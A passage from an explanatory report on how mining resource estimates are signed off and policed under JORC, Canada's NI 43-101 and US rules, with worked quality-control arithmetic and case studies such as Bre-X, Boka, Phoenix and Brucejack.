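| Personal inspection | Comment on visits, or explain their absence | At least one signer, with a seasonal delay for some early-stage properties | Describe it, or explain its absence |
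| Data verification | Checklist entries | Signer describes steps, limits and opinion | Signer describes steps, limits and opinion |
| Name on the report | Individual | Individual | Individual, or an outside firm |

The company's own quality control, which tests only the laboratory, is separate from all this.

### A standard, a blank and a duplicate

Suppose the company with the invented deposit adds one standard, one blank and one duplicate for every 20 of its 320 real samples, which makes 16 of each.

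The standard is a packet of powdered rock with a known grade of 3.00 grams per tonne and a standard deviation of 0.10. JORC's checklist covers whether the company established acceptable accuracy and precision but gives no numbers. A common working limit is three standard deviations either side of the known grade, or 2.70 to 3.30 here. If measurement errors follow the normal distribution, a sound laboratory's results will fall outside these limits for about one standard in 370. A single failure among 16 is therefore a good reason to have the laboratory repeat that batch.

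The limit is worse at catching a small, steady error. If the laboratory reads 5 per cent high, its results for the standard will average 3.15, and each one still has a 93 per cent chance of falling below 3.30. All 16 will pass about one time in three. A signer who only counts failures may therefore miss the error, but averaging the results will reveal it. With 16 results, the standard error of the average is only 0.10/√16, or 0.025, so 3.15 is six standard errors too high.

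The company accepts a blank result below 0.05 grams per tonne. If a blank that follows a rich sample reads 0.24, the crusher probably still had gold dust in it. The duplicate is a second portion of a crushed sample. Results of 5.0 and 5.6 differ by 11 per cent of their average, which is within the company's limit of 20 per cent. A much larger gap could come from coarse gold, careless splitting or swapped labels.

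Suppose the rock in that last sample really contains 0.05 grams of gold per tonne, and someone stirred more gold into the bag before it reached the laboratory. Adding a little under 20 milligrams would raise a four-kilogram sample to 5.0 grams per tonne.

| Quality control sample | Limit (grams per tonne unless stated) | Results if the rock is genuine | Results if someone salted the bag |
|---|---|---|---|
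| Standard | 2.70 to 3.30 | 3.12, pass | 3.12, pass |
| Blank | Below 0.05 | 0.02, pass | 0.02, pass |
| Duplicate | Within 20 per cent | 5.0 and 5.6, pass | 5.0 and 5.6, pass |

The results are the same because all three tests measure the laboratory's error, which is only one part of an assay:

assay = g + s + e

Here g and s are again the real and the added gold, and e is the laboratory's error. The standard and the blank have known grades and contain no added gold, so their results differ from those grades only by e. The duplicate has the same g and s as the original, so subtracting one result from the other cancels both and leaves e₁ − e₂. Sending more standards or using a better laboratory would therefore measure e more precisely but would not reveal s.

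### How a signer could catch the salted sample

The signer needs a measurement without s in it. The company in the example kept half of each metre of core, so the signer can choose ten intervals without notice, watch someone cut them, seal the pieces and take them to a laboratory the signer has chosen. If the salter tampered with the crushed rock, the new assays contain only g and e. The first result is likely to be near 0.05 where the database has 5.0, and ten such results would rule out an innocent explanation.

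Little core remained at Busang, so to check the results a signer would have had to drill a new hole beside an old one, as Freeport did. Under JORC's checklist, signers now report whether a quarter, half or all of the core was sent for assay, and how the company kept samples secure. A company with Bre-X's procedures would have to disclose that it crushed nearly all its core or explain why it left this out, and an alert investor could question either answer.

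The signer could also test for salting by secretly placing a blank, a numbered bag of barren rock, among the samples at the drill site, in a stretch where the geology suggests gold. A salter who doesn't know which bag is the blank may add gold to it, and the laboratory will then find gold in barren rock. This works only if the blank looks like its neighbours and goes in before the salter reaches the bags.

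Other respectable checks would miss the salting. If the signer compares all 320 assays in the database with the laboratory's original certificates, every number will match, because the certificates accurately record the assays of salted rock. The comparison is still worth doing because it catches typing errors and altered records. Recalculating the resource would also miss the salting. So would a site visit in which the signer walks round the camp and looks at the sample store, as one of Kilborn's engineers did.

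Ten samples are enough to detect fraud on Busang's scale, but not more modest exaggeration. Suppose salting had raised the grades by 20 per cent, and that natural differences between the two halves of a core have a standard deviation of 50 per cent. The average of ten comparisons then has a standard error of about 16 per cent (50/√10), so a 20 per cent gap could easily be due to chance. The signer would need 25 samples to reduce the standard error to 10 per cent, half the size of the gap, and more to be confident enough to accuse anyone.

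The codes leave all these choices to the signer. In Canada a signer could visit the property, review the laboratory's certificates, truthfully describe both steps and declare the data adequate. But the description is public, so an investor can at least see whether the signer took any samples.

### Several signers for one report

A feasibility study needs geologists, mining engineers, metallurgists and people who understand permits and taxes. JORC expects a resource signer to assess a range of matters that Mining Monthly called almost impossible for one person to cover. Mining Monthly also thought the idea of an all-knowing signer led investors to expect too much protection.

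All three regimes allow several people to split the work. In Canada, each signer lists the items they are responsible for in a certificate. The US rule requires each person to sign, and the report must identify which sections each one prepared. JORC recommends identifying each Competent Person's contribution where the division is clear. If only one person signs the documentation under JORC, that person is responsible for all of it, including parts others prepared.

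No regime requires a lead signer who answers for the whole report, so mistakes can go unnoticed where one section relies on another. In the invented deposit, one geologist might sign for the data and another for the estimate. The first correctly reports that tests on fresh rock gave a density of 2.7 tonnes per cubic metre. The second applies 2.7 to the whole sheet, although the top 50 metres, a quarter of the volume, are weathered rock with a density of 2.2. The error adds 100,000 tonnes, nearly 5 per cent of the total. The second geologist is probably at fault, but only the first had looked at the weathered core. A single signer for both sections would have been more likely to notice the error.

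JORC has a stricter rule for some work from outside the profession. When an Australian-listed company wants to report an overseas estimate by someone who belongs to no recognised body, the company must nominate a Competent Person to take full responsibility for the estimate. The guidance includes a warning to that person against "rubber-stamping". Apart from the general duty to be satisfied with others' work, this rule is the Code's closest parallel to the position of a signer who receives a finished draft from a model.

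In the United States, an outside firm of mining experts can sign in its own name, without naming the employee who did the work. SAMCODE notes that the firm then carries the liability instead of the individual. Investors may prefer this, since a firm can usually pay more in damages than a geologist can. But they can't look up who did the work, and the signature loses most of its personal accountability. The mining company's own employees must still consent individually.

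### Specialists and disclaimers

Signers also rely on people who could not sign, such as lawyers and tax advisers. In Canada, a signer who relies on an outside expert or the company for legal, political, environmental or tax matters can disclaim responsibility for that information if they name the source and show which parts of the report depend on it. They cannot otherwise disclaim responsibility for their own part of the report or limit how far others may rely on it. A Canadian signer today could not avoid responsibility for their own items by making them conditional on the samples being valid, as Kilborn did, although a different signer could take responsibility for the samples in the report.

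The US rule treats the two sources differently. A signer may use the work of an outside specialist, such as an environmental consultant, but may not disclaim any of it. For information from the mining company, the signer may declare reliance in six areas:

- economic assumptions such as interest rates
- marketing plans within the company's control
- legal matters outside the signer's expertise
- environmental matters outside the signer's expertise
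- the company's commitments to local people
- governmental factors outside the signer's expertise

The signer must describe this reliance in a separate section and explain why it is reasonable. In a registration statement, the eCFR text then excludes those matters from what the signer has certified for purposes of Section 11 of the Securities Act, which lets investors sue experts.

This creates an odd incentive to accept the company's account rather than hire a consultant. A signer who hires an environmental consultant remains responsible for the consultant's mistakes, while one who accepts the company's account of the same matter can avoid Section 11 liability for it. The signer's duty to justify the reliance limits this incentive somewhat. Assays and geological data are not on the list, so a signer can't rely on the company in this way for what is in the ground.

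### Reforms not yet in force

Both JORC and the Canadian regulators have proposed changes to these duties. JORC released a draft in August 2024 and received more than 8,200 comments. In its presentation of the draft, JORC proposed that every Competent Person upload a CV to a public page on its website, take a free online induction and include a statement of relevant experience in each report. JORC kept the CV proposal after the consultation, subject to legal advice about privacy, and by its March 2026 update the CV had become the Record of Relevant Experience. Signers would still assess themselves, but readers could compare their claims with their career histories.

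The 2024 draft also created a formal role of Specialist for contributors outside the signer's field. The role was unpopular, and JORC (2025) reported that many objections concerned specialists in environmental, social and governance matters. Many specialties had no suitable Australian professional organisation, and respondents feared paperwork and confusion over accountability. The next draft dropped the role. According to Allens' *Latest updates to the next version of the JORC Code* (2025), signers could still use specialists' contributions if they had a reasonable basis, but should review and understand the material. The committee also planned to define the parts of a public report for which a Competent Person is responsible, which could settle some arguments about who is accountable.

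The new Code was not in force by late August 2026. In May, JORC (2026) described the review as nearing completion, and AusIMM's *An update on the JORC Code Review* (2026) advertised another briefing for 20 August. On 25 August, the mining company South32 published new figures for a Chilean copper mine under the 2012 edition, in *61% Increase in Sierra Gorda Ore Reserve Estimate*.

Canada's proposed replacement would be the first significant update in 14 years, according to Blakes' *CSA Proposes Amendments to Modernize and Streamline Canada's Mining Disclosure Standards* (2025). Work done before professional registration would no longer count towards the five years of experience. The proposal would also remove the seasonal delay for inspections, and a signer would have to inspect an early-stage property before the company filed the report. Signers would also have to explain more fully how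 they verified the data. This last change is the most relevant to salting because it would make a cursory check easier to spot, though a signer could still describe a check that involved no sampling.

The comment period closed on 10 October 2025, according to Goodmans' *Modernizing NI 43-101* (2025). The Alberta Securities Commission's *Regulatory Instrument Details*, a register of notices on the instrument with entries up to May 2026, lists consultations and proposals but no final replacement. Canadian signers therefore appear to be working under the existing rule, which allows a late visit.

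## How signers are policed

Signers judge their own competence and describe their own checks, so the regime depends on someone else to notice when they do either badly. Exchange staff and securities regulators read some technical reports, but they normally see only the published document. Professional bodies can investigate the work behind a report, but they usually learn of a problem only when someone complains.

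| Layer | Who can start it | What can happen to the signer |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange query | Exchange staff | Nothing directly, because the company makes the correction |
| Regulator's review | Securities regulator | Has to correct and re-sign the report, and may face a complaint to a professional body |
| Regulator's hearing | Securities regulator's staff | Financial penalty, ban from roles in the securities markets |
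| Professional discipline | Investors, other members, regulators | Warning, compulsory course, limits on practice, suspension, expulsion, sometimes a fine |
| Civil suit | Investors | Damages |
| Prosecution | Public prosecutors or, in Ontario, the securities commission | Fine, prison |

### Queries, reviews and refiling

In Australia, the stock exchange uses its power over listed companies mainly to police the wording of their announcements. According to ACB News' *ASX Tightens Disclosure Expectations for Listed Mining Companies*, which draws on advice from the law firm HWL Ebsworth, the exchange is likely to challenge a production target that rests largely on inferred resources. It may also reject an announcement, or require the company to retract or correct it, if the company has estimated mineralisation from photographs without assays. In these cases the exchange deals with the company,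 and the signer may lose some standing with the client but nothing else.

Securities regulators can examine technical reports more closely, but they read only some of them. In Canada, a report becomes public when the company files it, and no one has to approve it first. The Ontario Securities Commission's 2013 *Report on Staff's Review of Technical Reports by Ontario Mining Issuers* reminds companies and signers that staff do not review every report and cannot certify any. The commission has the most leverage when a company wants to sell new shares, because unresolved faults in a report can delay the prospectus.

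The usual remedy for a serious fault is a corrected report. According to *Fixing Errors in Technical Reports* (2025), a guide by the Canadian law firm Cassels, the company files an amended version with a new date and issues a press release explaining the change. Every signer must sign a new certificate and consent, and the original report stays in the public filing system permanently. If staff at Ontario's securities commission found the error, the company also spends three years on the commission's public Refilings and Errors List. British Columbia, the other province that deals with many mining companies, has no such register. Ontario's list is organized by company, so it does not give investors a signer's record of refilings.

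When a regulator does more than require a company to refile a report, it often pursues the company's officers. Mining Weekly's *BC market regulator settles with Nickel One president* describes a deficient 2017 report for which a signer had made no current inspection of the property. The company's president settled with the regulator.

### Two Canadian reviews

Regulators have published two systematic reviews of Canadian technical reports. In one, staff at the Ontario Securities Commission reviewed 50 of the 460 reports that the province's mining companies had filed in the year to June 2012. They chose a representative set by exchange, location, type of deposit and stage of development. Forty of the 50 reports (80 per cent) broke the rules in some way, and 20 (40 per cent) had at least one major fault. The commission called this level of compliance unacceptable.

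Many of the faults would have mattered to an investor. A quarter of the reports with a resource estimate left out required information, such as the metal price or the lowest grade the signer counted as worth mining. More than a third did not disclose risks specific to the project, which the commission says can include doubtful water rights or a possible civil war. Some economic studies showed what would happen if metal prices rose but not if they fell. Staff also found 24 per cent of certificates deficient, although the certificate is the simplest part of the report and one of the first things regulators check. A few signers had not signed or dated theirs.

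The second review, the Canadian Securities Administrators' *Review of Mineral Resource Estimates in Technical Reports* (2020), was national and covered only resource estimates. Seven staff from three provinces read 86 reports in 2018 and scored each on 33 elements, most of them on a five-point scale. To test the scoring, a referee picked three of the reports at random and had staff who had not seen them score them again, for a total of nine repeat reviews. The new scores differed from the old by less than half a standard deviation, which is good agreement, though three reports are a small sample.

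Staff wrote to ten companies, and all ten refiled. Six had to explain their estimates better, and four had to change them:

- one moved material to a lower resource category
- one reduced the tonnage or grade
- one recalculated the whole estimate and verified the old data behind it
- one withdrew the estimate

So about one report in twenty contained an estimate that failed a careful review by someone outside the company. The true share of wrong estimates is probably higher, because staff had only the documents and couldn't test core or samples. A report based on salted samples could have scored well on all 33 elements.

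Data verification was among the weakest areas. More than 20 per cent of reports described it incompletely, rising to almost 30 per cent where much of the data came from a property's earlier owners. More than half described the company's quality control in more detail than they needed to, but the regulators reminded signers that this does not replace their own verification. Signers who described their verification incompletely had not shown that they had properly done the check that matters most against a fraud like Bre-X. Some may have done it and described it badly, but a reader cannot tell which ones.

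The two reviews measured different things, so they do not show that serious faults fell from 40 per cent to 12 per cent in five or six years.

| | Ontario review, published 2013 | National review, done in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports read | 50 | 86 |
| Reports on projects with an economic study | 19 | None |
| What staff judged | The whole reporting form | The resource estimate and the data behind it |
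| Main result | 40 per cent had a major fault | 12 per cent had to refile |

Economic studies were a major problem in Ontario, where 37 per cent of the reports that needed one explained it inadequately, and the national review left out projects that needed them. A major fault is also not the same as a refiling, and Ontario did not publish how many refilings followed its review. The Ontario reports date from the first year of a revised form, when signers were still getting used to it. The Ontario sample was also small. Even if staff had drawn it at random, the margin of error would put the share of reports with major faults between about 27 and 53 per cent.

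### Few complaints and many faults in Australia

Australia's professional bodies historically waited for complaints and received very few. The Australian Institute of Geoscientists (AIG) received one in 2020. According to AIG's *2021 President's Report* (2021), the securities regulator, ASIC, doubted that compliance with the JORC Code was as good as the low number of complaints suggested.

In May 2021 the Australian Institute of Geoscientists (AIG) began reading randomly chosen company announcements itself. AIG's *JORC Code Compliance Review* found that almost one in five did not adequately comply. The most common fault, accounting for more than 20 per cent of all faults, was failing to name a Competent Person. Other announcements named someone who was not eligible, or a geologist who had signed for complex metallurgy. Some described undrilled prospects as "world-class". Most of the announcements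 (84 per cent) concerned exploration. Only about 6 per cent were resource or reserve estimates, the documents investors rely on most, so the review is weak evidence about them.

The review led to 37 complaints, some about companies and some about signers. AIG sent the complaints about companies to the exchange, and several companies reissued their announcements. The complaints about signers' work all concerned procedure. AIG contacted its own members to suggest improvements and passed the cases of AusIMM members to AusIMM. AIG's ethics committee disciplined nobody.

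Faulty reports far outnumber complaints. Companies issued 2,980 JORC reports in 2021, according to Waltho and colleagues. If the institute's deficiency rate held across all of these, well over 500 were deficient. AusIMM, the larger of the two professional bodies, received twelve complaints that year, and AIG had received one the year before. ASIC's suspicion was correct, at least about the small faults.

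### How often professional bodies punish anyone

AusIMM's *Annual Compliance Report 2022* (2022) records eight complaints that year, down from twelve in 2021. One of the eight lapsed because the company promptly amended its announcement, and another led to a warning and a reissued report. The 2023 edition records four complaints, which ended in two warnings, a caution and a dismissal. The 2025 edition records six.

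Ontario licenses geoscientists by law, and its regulator has stronger powers but also receives few complaints. Professional Geoscientists Ontario's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) lists 21 complaints in 2025, up from seven in 2024, among about 3,000 registrants. The rise is weak evidence about technical reports, because three original complaints that each named several people account for eight of the 21, and the regulator notes that a growing share of complaints concern staffing, money or communication.

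Few complaints reach a hearing. Professional Geoscientists Ontario's *Discipline Committee Hearings and Decisions* lists seven decisions between 2013 and 2021, and not all of them were about signed work. In the earliest, the Association of Professional Geoscientists of Ontario's *Decision and Reasons for Decision* (2013), the regulator punished a member who had been criminally convicted of taking bribes from contractors. Its latest penalty, in *PGO v Long*, was for unprofessional emails and online posts.

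These figures show that a signer is very unlikely to face professional discipline. They don't show that signers do good work, because the number of complaints depends on how many people notice a fault and report it. Shareholders have little reason to complain. Professional Geoscientists Ontario's *Complaints Brochure* explains that a complaint cannot win back any money, and under the Government of Ontario's regulation the person who complains is not a party to the case. Securities regulators have brought several of the serious cases. The Ontario commission, for instance, complained about Dennis Patron, a geologist whom a small exploration company had named as its Qualified Person in a series of inaccurate press releases. In the Association of Professional Geoscientists of Ontario's *Decision and Reasons for Decision* (2016), the panel suspended him for six months and required him to pass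 a course before estimating any resource and to have a peer approve his next report.

### Peter George and the 10.6 million ounces

In June 2012 Barkerville Gold Mines announced that its Cow Mountain deposit in British Columbia held 10.6 million ounces of gold in the indicated category. The previous estimate, from 2006, was 431,000 ounces. Peter George, an independent geologist, signed the 2012 estimate. In August the British Columbia Securities Commission stopped trading in the company's shares and ordered a new report from a different signer, according to *Frank Callaghan to pay $30,000 fine for 43-101 breach*. The new report, from June 2013, gave 1.04 million indicated ounces and 3.94 million inferred.

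The commission also complained to the province's professional regulator, then called APEGBC. The Northern Miner's *Peter George fined and sanctioned for QP work* describes what George admitted in a consent order, which avoided a public hearing. Several of the faults were errors of method. He had cut long assay intervals into one-foot pieces, which increased the number of data points without adding any new measurements. He had also used one density for the whole deposit and argued that the highest assays needed no cap.

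A cap is an upper limit on sample values that stops a few rich samples from dominating an estimate. If nine samples each contain 2 grams per tonne and a tenth contains 200, the average is 21.8. With a cap of 30 grams per tonne, the average is 4.8. George had tested a cap of his own, and it changed the result significantly, which should have warned him that a few assays accounted for much of the gold.

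The regulator also found that the estimate did not appear to rest on independently verified data. George had used undocumented or incomplete data from other people, and offered only a "bare assurance" that its quality was adequate. This is much like what Kilborn did at Busang, although nobody suggested that Cow Mountain had been salted. Two reports George wrote in 2011 for another company, Rubicon Minerals, also fell below the standard.

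George agreed to pay C$20,000 in costs and a fine of C$15,000, below the legal maximum of C$25,000. He kept his licence, but he could estimate resources only alongside other geoscientists who took responsibility for the figures, and he had to take a course on the Canadian rule. APEGBC announced the outcome in January 2016, almost three and a half years after the report.

The same announcement, APEGBC's *Discipline Cases Highlight Improper Public Disclosure for Two Mineral Exploration Projects* (2016), covered a harsher penalty for a signer, Ian Foreman, who failed to prevent or correct a company's false public statements about a Californian mine. The regulator suspended him for two years and ordered him to pay C$80,000 in costs. A signer's duties therefore extend to how the company uses the signer's name.

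### John Archibald and the borrowed estimate

John Archibald signed for an estimate that somebody else had calculated. James Voisin, who ran the exploration company now called QcX Gold, had obtained it from a consultant. The consultant warned Voisin that the figures were "twitchy" and should be used with caution. Voisin replied that they would not go into any public document, but then encouraged Archibald to repackage them as a technical report. Archibald, who had little experience of resource estimates and did not know about the warnings, signed all the necessary certificates. According to the British Columbia Securities Commission's *QcX Gold Corp* (2022), he was apparently not paid for the work.

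In 2018, Ontario's geoscience regulator, of which he was a member, suspended him for three months, required him to take a course before estimating another resource, and ordered a peer review of his next report.

The securities commission took more than four years longer and was much tougher. In October 2022 it banned Archibald for ten years from acting as a director, officer, promoter or consultant in the securities markets and imposed a penalty of C$75,000. Its panel took the earlier suspension into account but said its own concern was the public markets. The panel wrote that Archibald and Voisin should have been gatekeepers but "they did the opposite." Voisin, who had also sold shares while hiding later estimates, received a permanent ban and a penalty of C$130,000, and had to give up C$36,790 in gains.

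The panel set Archibald's penalty somewhat below the C$100,000 that the commission's staff had asked for. He was 75, and the panel accepted that he had almost no money. It saw limited public benefit in a penalty that someone can't pay, but it still wanted to deter other signers.

The signature identified Archibald as the person to blame, but he had signed off on figures he was not qualified to judge. The consultant, the only person who knew the figures' weaknesses, had not consented to their use and would probably have warned Archibald if he had called.

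### Lawsuits and prosecutions

Investors who want compensation have to go to court. In Canada, those who bought or sold shares while a false statement in a report stood uncorrected can sue the company, its directors and officers, and the signer. Cassels notes that they do not have to prove they relied on the statement, but they need the court's permission to sue. In Ontario, this means persuading a judge that they are acting in good faith and have a reasonable chance of winning at trial. The province's Securities Act makes signers liable only if they consented in writing to the use of their report. It caps what they pay at C$1 million or their earnings from the company over the previous year, whichever is greater, unless they knew the statement was false.

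In the United States, Section 11 of the Securities Act covers registration statements, the documents companies use to offer new shares. Anyone who bought those shares can sue a signer over the part the signer prepared, without proving that the signer meant to deceive. Damages cannot exceed the shares' offering price, but the Act sets no separate limit for an individual geologist. For statements in other documents, investors generally rely on the anti-fraud rule, which requires them to show that the signer lied or was reckless.

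Ontario's law and Section 11 give signers much the same defence if they can show that a reasonable investigation gave them good grounds for believing the report. This is the one layer of policing that directly rewards checking. A signer who had sent fresh core to another laboratory would have much stronger evidence for a judge than one who had only toured the camp. The defence works even if the estimate turns out to be wrong, so it doesn't guarantee a correct figure.

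Criminal law seldom applies, because fraud requires dishonesty and a signer who carelessly accepts bad data has not been dishonest. The Ontario Securities Commission can also prosecute misleading disclosure, which carries a maximum sentence of five years less a day in prison. It prosecuted Felderhof, but his acquittal showed that a court might let a geologist rely heavily on the fact that other experts had not raised concerns.

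### Does the threat of punishment make signers careful?

Regulators believe that naming signers helps. Alberta's securities commission reasoned in a 2012 case that signers "have a stake in good disclosure by having their names attached", and the British Columbia Securities Commission quoted the case in its decision on QcX. That stake depends on the chance of getting caught as well as the penalty.

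Suppose a signer can save C$20,000 by not collecting fresh samples. Suppose also that regulators read one report in ten, and that one in ten of the reports they read leads to a disciplinary case. Both rates are invented and are probably higher than the real ones. The signer then has a 1 per cent chance of facing a case. If the case costs C$35,000, as George's did, the expected loss is C$350. A case would have to cost more than C$2 million for the expected loss to exceed the saving.

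Only losing a career would cost a signer anything near that figure. A consultant who earns C$200,000 a year would lose C$2 million over a ten-year ban, but bans like Archibald's are rare. Clients might also stop hiring someone with a bad record, but they often wouldn't know about it. In a case described in AIG's *Complaints Update*, the institute found that a member had breached the JORC Code and told the member so in confidence.

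The best argument for deterrence is that some reports are more likely to be caught than others. Extreme claims attract attention. When Barkerville claimed that a deposit had grown to more than 24 times its previous size, the regulator stopped trading in its shares within about two months. An estimate that is 20 per cent too high looks like hundreds of others. Deterrence is therefore probably strongest against wild exaggeration and weak against ordinary carelessness, where the worst outcome is probably having to refile the report.

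Deterrence also works only on signers who know they are breaking the rules, and many of the Australian signers apparently did not. Most of the members AIG contacted thanked the institute for its comments, and some asked it to look at further announcements before release. A letter from a colleague may have improved their reports more than a larger fine would have.

No clean before-and-after study can settle whether Canada's sign-off rule worked. Canada introduced the rule everywhere at once, which left no province for comparison, and provinces began licensing geoscientists at about the same time. Investors and laboratories also had their own reasons to be more careful so soon after Bre-X. The absence of a second Bre-X would not prove much. If frauds of that size happened on average once in 30 years without any rule, there would still be a 43 per cent chance (e to the power −25/30) of seeing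 none in the 25 years after 2001.

Cases in which a signer refuses to sign would be better evidence, but they rarely become public. One did because the company now called Multi-Metal Development filed the technical report anyway, in November 2019, with the electronic signature of a signer who had refused to consent to it. The signer told the company that he had not agreed, which led it to retract the report 23 days after filing. In *Re Multi-Metal* (2026), a British Columbia Securities Commission panel ordered the company to pay C$15,000. The signer may have been protecting investors, his licence or his savings, but in any case he had read the report closely enough to refuse.

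## Signed reports that proved wrong after Bre-X

Since 2001, Canadian mining companies have needed a Qualified Person to take responsibility for every resource estimate they publish, yet investors have lost large sums on signed estimates. At Boka in China, the company's own Qualified Person falsified the assays that outside signers relied on. At Phoenix in Ontario, the assays were sound, but the signed estimate was about eight times as large as the one that replaced it. At Brucejack in British Columbia, two respected consultancies disagreed about whether the deposit had a valid resource.

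### Boka: false numbers in the database

John Paterson ran Southwestern Resources, a Vancouver exploration company, from about 1991. He was also its largest shareholder and its Qualified Person, which the Canadian rule permitted, as Investment Executive pointed out. In December 2002 the company announced excellent assays from Boka, a gold project in Yunnan province. By January 2004 Southwestern's market value exceeded C$800 million, according to Baines (2008) in *Southwestern collapse awakens ghosts of Bre-X*.

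In *John Gregory Paterson* (2009), a settlement with the British Columbia Securities Commission, Paterson agreed that the laboratories had sent their assay certificates to him alone. He could therefore inflate the results without salting any samples. He put higher figures into the company's database, drafted the press releases by hand for his assistant to type, and signed off the final versions. Consultants later found 433 discrepancies in 24 press releases issued between March 2003 and February 2007. In at least 60 places, Southwestern had reported significant gold where the laboratory had found almost none.

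| Press release | Length of drill hole (metres) | Reported grade (grams per tonne) | Actual grade (grams per tonne) | Reported grade as a multiple of actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2004 | 205.45 | 3.08 | 0.143 | 22 |
| 21 June 2006 | 146.95 | 2.95 | 1.074 | 2.7 |
| 13 February 2007 | 583.14 | 2.18 | 0.582 | 3.7 |
| 21 February 2007 | 71.8 | 8.67 | 1.462 | 5.9 |

In January 2007 two consultants from SRK, a large mining consultancy, completed a technical report on Boka's main zones. They estimated 3.06 million ounces of measured and indicated gold, using a database that Southwestern supplied. Southwestern Resources' *Form 40-F* (2007) describes their checks. SRK visited the laboratories, found that four of the project's standards were unreliable, and complained that the company had sent too few duplicates. Only 33 of the 431 duplicate pairs came from rock that had first assayed above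 0.5 grams per tonne. SRK therefore asked for stored powder from the gold-bearing intervals to be assayed again. The new assays showed no significant bias in the old ones.

That result is puzzling, because a repeat assay should have exposed a grade that Paterson had multiplied by four. He may have passed the new results to SRK, as he had passed the original certificates to the company, or he may have left the grades of most of the chosen samples unaltered. Either way, the signers had asked for a sensible check, and its result was reassuring.

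The database entry for a falsified sample was:

database value = g + e + f

As before, g is the real gold and e is the laboratory's error, while f is what Paterson added. The certificate contains only g + e, so subtracting it from the database value leaves f. This comparison would have missed the salting at Busang, but it would have exposed the fraud at Boka quickly if the signer had obtained the certificates directly from the laboratory. If someone has altered 2 per cent of the entries in a database, a signer who compares 100 random entries with their certificates has an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Comparing 150 raises the chance to 95 per cent, and starting with the best drill holes would be quicker than sampling at random.

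Paterson knew that fresh samples would also expose him. Southwestern had promised investors a prefeasibility study, which would involve independent verification of the assays. The sentencing judge, Harbans Dhillon, found that Paterson sent US$500,000 to John Zhang, the project manager at Boka, to stop independent samples from leaving the site. *Geologist John Paterson Goes To Jail* (Caswell, 2013) reports that Zhang mixed, moved and misplaced drill core.

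Paterson was exposed after Southwestern announced on 18 June 2007 that the study would be late. Shareholders complained to the chairman, and Paterson resigned the next day. His colleagues then compared the certificates with the press releases. On 19 July the company withdrew every result it had published on Boka, and its shares fell from C$6.34 to C$2.90 in a day. *Boka resource shrivels* (Stakiw, 2007) reported a new estimate of 337,000 ounces, all of it inferred.

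Paterson accepted a lifetime ban from managing public companies and promised never to act as a Qualified Person for one again. He pleaded guilty to four counts of fraud and in January 2013 was sentenced to six years in prison. Dhillon put investors' losses at C$260.5 million. Investors recovered C$15.5 million in a class-action settlement, more than half of it from Paterson and his wife, according to The Northern Miner's *Livin' la vida Boka* (2013).

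A stricter declaration would not have stopped a signer who was willing to lie in 24 press releases. Southwestern's chairman, David Black, was too pessimistic when he concluded that "when you have two geologists in cahoots, 43-101 really doesn't work," because the check that ended the fraud did not depend on either geologist's honesty. In 2007 The Northern Miner's *No, Boka's not another Busang* suggested that companies file the assay certificates with their press releases, so that anyone could compare the two. The laboratory would have to file the certificates itself, because someone who alters a database can also alter a certificate.

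### Phoenix: good samples and a wrong model

In 2013 SRK estimated that the Phoenix deposit at Red Lake, Ontario, held about 3.3 million ounces of gold, roughly two thirds of it inferred. Nobody has suggested that the estimate was fraudulent. The project's owner was Rubicon Minerals, for which Peter George had written two substandard reports in 2011. Although the economic study based on SRK's figure was only a preliminary assessment, Rubicon went ahead with the mine. It raised US$75 million in February 2014 by selling part of its future gold, and borrowed another US$50 million in May 2015.

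Production began in June 2015 but stopped in November because the geology was more complicated than Rubicon had expected. In January 2016 the company published a new estimate, also by SRK, of 413,000 ounces. In *Rubicon Minerals Corp shares plunge as miner slashes its gold resources*, Koven (2016) called such a large fall from one study to the next "almost unheard of".

| Estimate | Measured and indicated gold (ounces) | Inferred gold (ounces) | Total (ounces) |
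|---|---|---|---|
| SRK, 2013 | 1,130,000 | About 2,200,000 | About 3,300,000 |
| SRK, 2016 | 106,000 | 307,000 | 413,000 |
| T. Maunula & Associates, 2020 | 811,000 | 464,000 | 1,275,000 |

Canadian Mining Journal's *Rubicon updates Phoenix resources* reports that the average grade of the indicated material fell from 8.52 to 6.73 grams per tonne, or 21 per cent, while its tonnage fell from 4.12 million to 492,000, or 88 per cent. The remaining rock was therefore still fairly rich. Most of the missing gold was in rock that the 2013 model classified as ore but the 2016 model did not.

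The signed *Technical Report for the Phoenix Gold Project, Red Lake, Ontario* (Bernier, Cole and colleagues, 2016) found the assays reliable and the sampling unbiased. The new evidence came from 561 extra drill holes, about 10,200 metres of underground workings, and trial mining. Underground, geologists could see that the later of two stages of gold followed narrow zones of sheared rock, mostly three metres wide or less, which cut across the main rock layers. The richest gold was where a shear zone crossed a favourable layer.

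Tonnage estimates depend heavily on whether the gold is continuous or confined to narrow shoots. Suppose two holes 50 metres apart both hit rich rock in the same layer. If the gold is continuous along the layer, all 50 metres between them are ore. If each hole has hit a separate shoot 10 metres wide, only 10 of the 50 metres are ore, and an estimator who assumes the gold is continuous overstates the tonnage fivefold, even though every assay is correct.

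A more demanding certificate would have made little difference, since SRK's staff had visited repeatedly from 2011, examined core and reviewed the database. Sending fresh pieces of core to another laboratory would not have helped either, because it would have confirmed the original grades. Rubicon needed closer drilling and some tunnels through the deposit before it committed itself to a mine. Tunnels are expensive, but discovering the problem after construction was expensive too. According to *Rubicon boosts measured and indicated resources at Phoenix by 110%*, Rubicon halted all work, spent much of 2016 trying to avoid bankruptcy, and hired a new chief executive to restructure the company.

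The 2016 estimate may have been too low. By 2020 a different firm had put the total at nearly 1.3 million ounces, according to Mining Journal's *Rubicon reports 38% increase in Phoenix resources*. Part of the increase came from counting rock with as little as 3 grams of gold per tonne, while SRK had required at least 4, so the two totals are not directly comparable. The 2020 total was still less than 40 per cent of the 2013 one.

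### Brucejack: two consultancies, opposite conclusions

Pretium Resources wanted to build a mine at Brucejack based on a November 2012 estimate by the consultancy Snowden. By June 2013 it was reporting 6.6 million ounces at an average of 13.6 grams per tonne. The gold is extremely patchy. According to *Pretivm Resources' stock drops after announcing bulk sample results*, drilling had hit 125 intersections of more than 1,000 grams per tonne, and in the 2013 underground programme such intersections occurred about once every 550 metres. The estimated size of such a resource depends heavily on how far into the surrounding rock the estimator applies each of those few results.

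Pretium decided to test Snowden's model by digging out 10,000 tonnes of rock, the most the law allowed. It hired Strathcona, the firm that had exposed Bre-X, as the independent Qualified Person for the test. According to The Northern Miner's *Pretium moves forward despite Strathcona's exit*, Strathcona planned to run the rock through a sample tower, which would take two 30-kilogram samples from every 100 tonnes, and to judge the model by the assays. Pretium would also mill all the rock and weigh the gold that came out.

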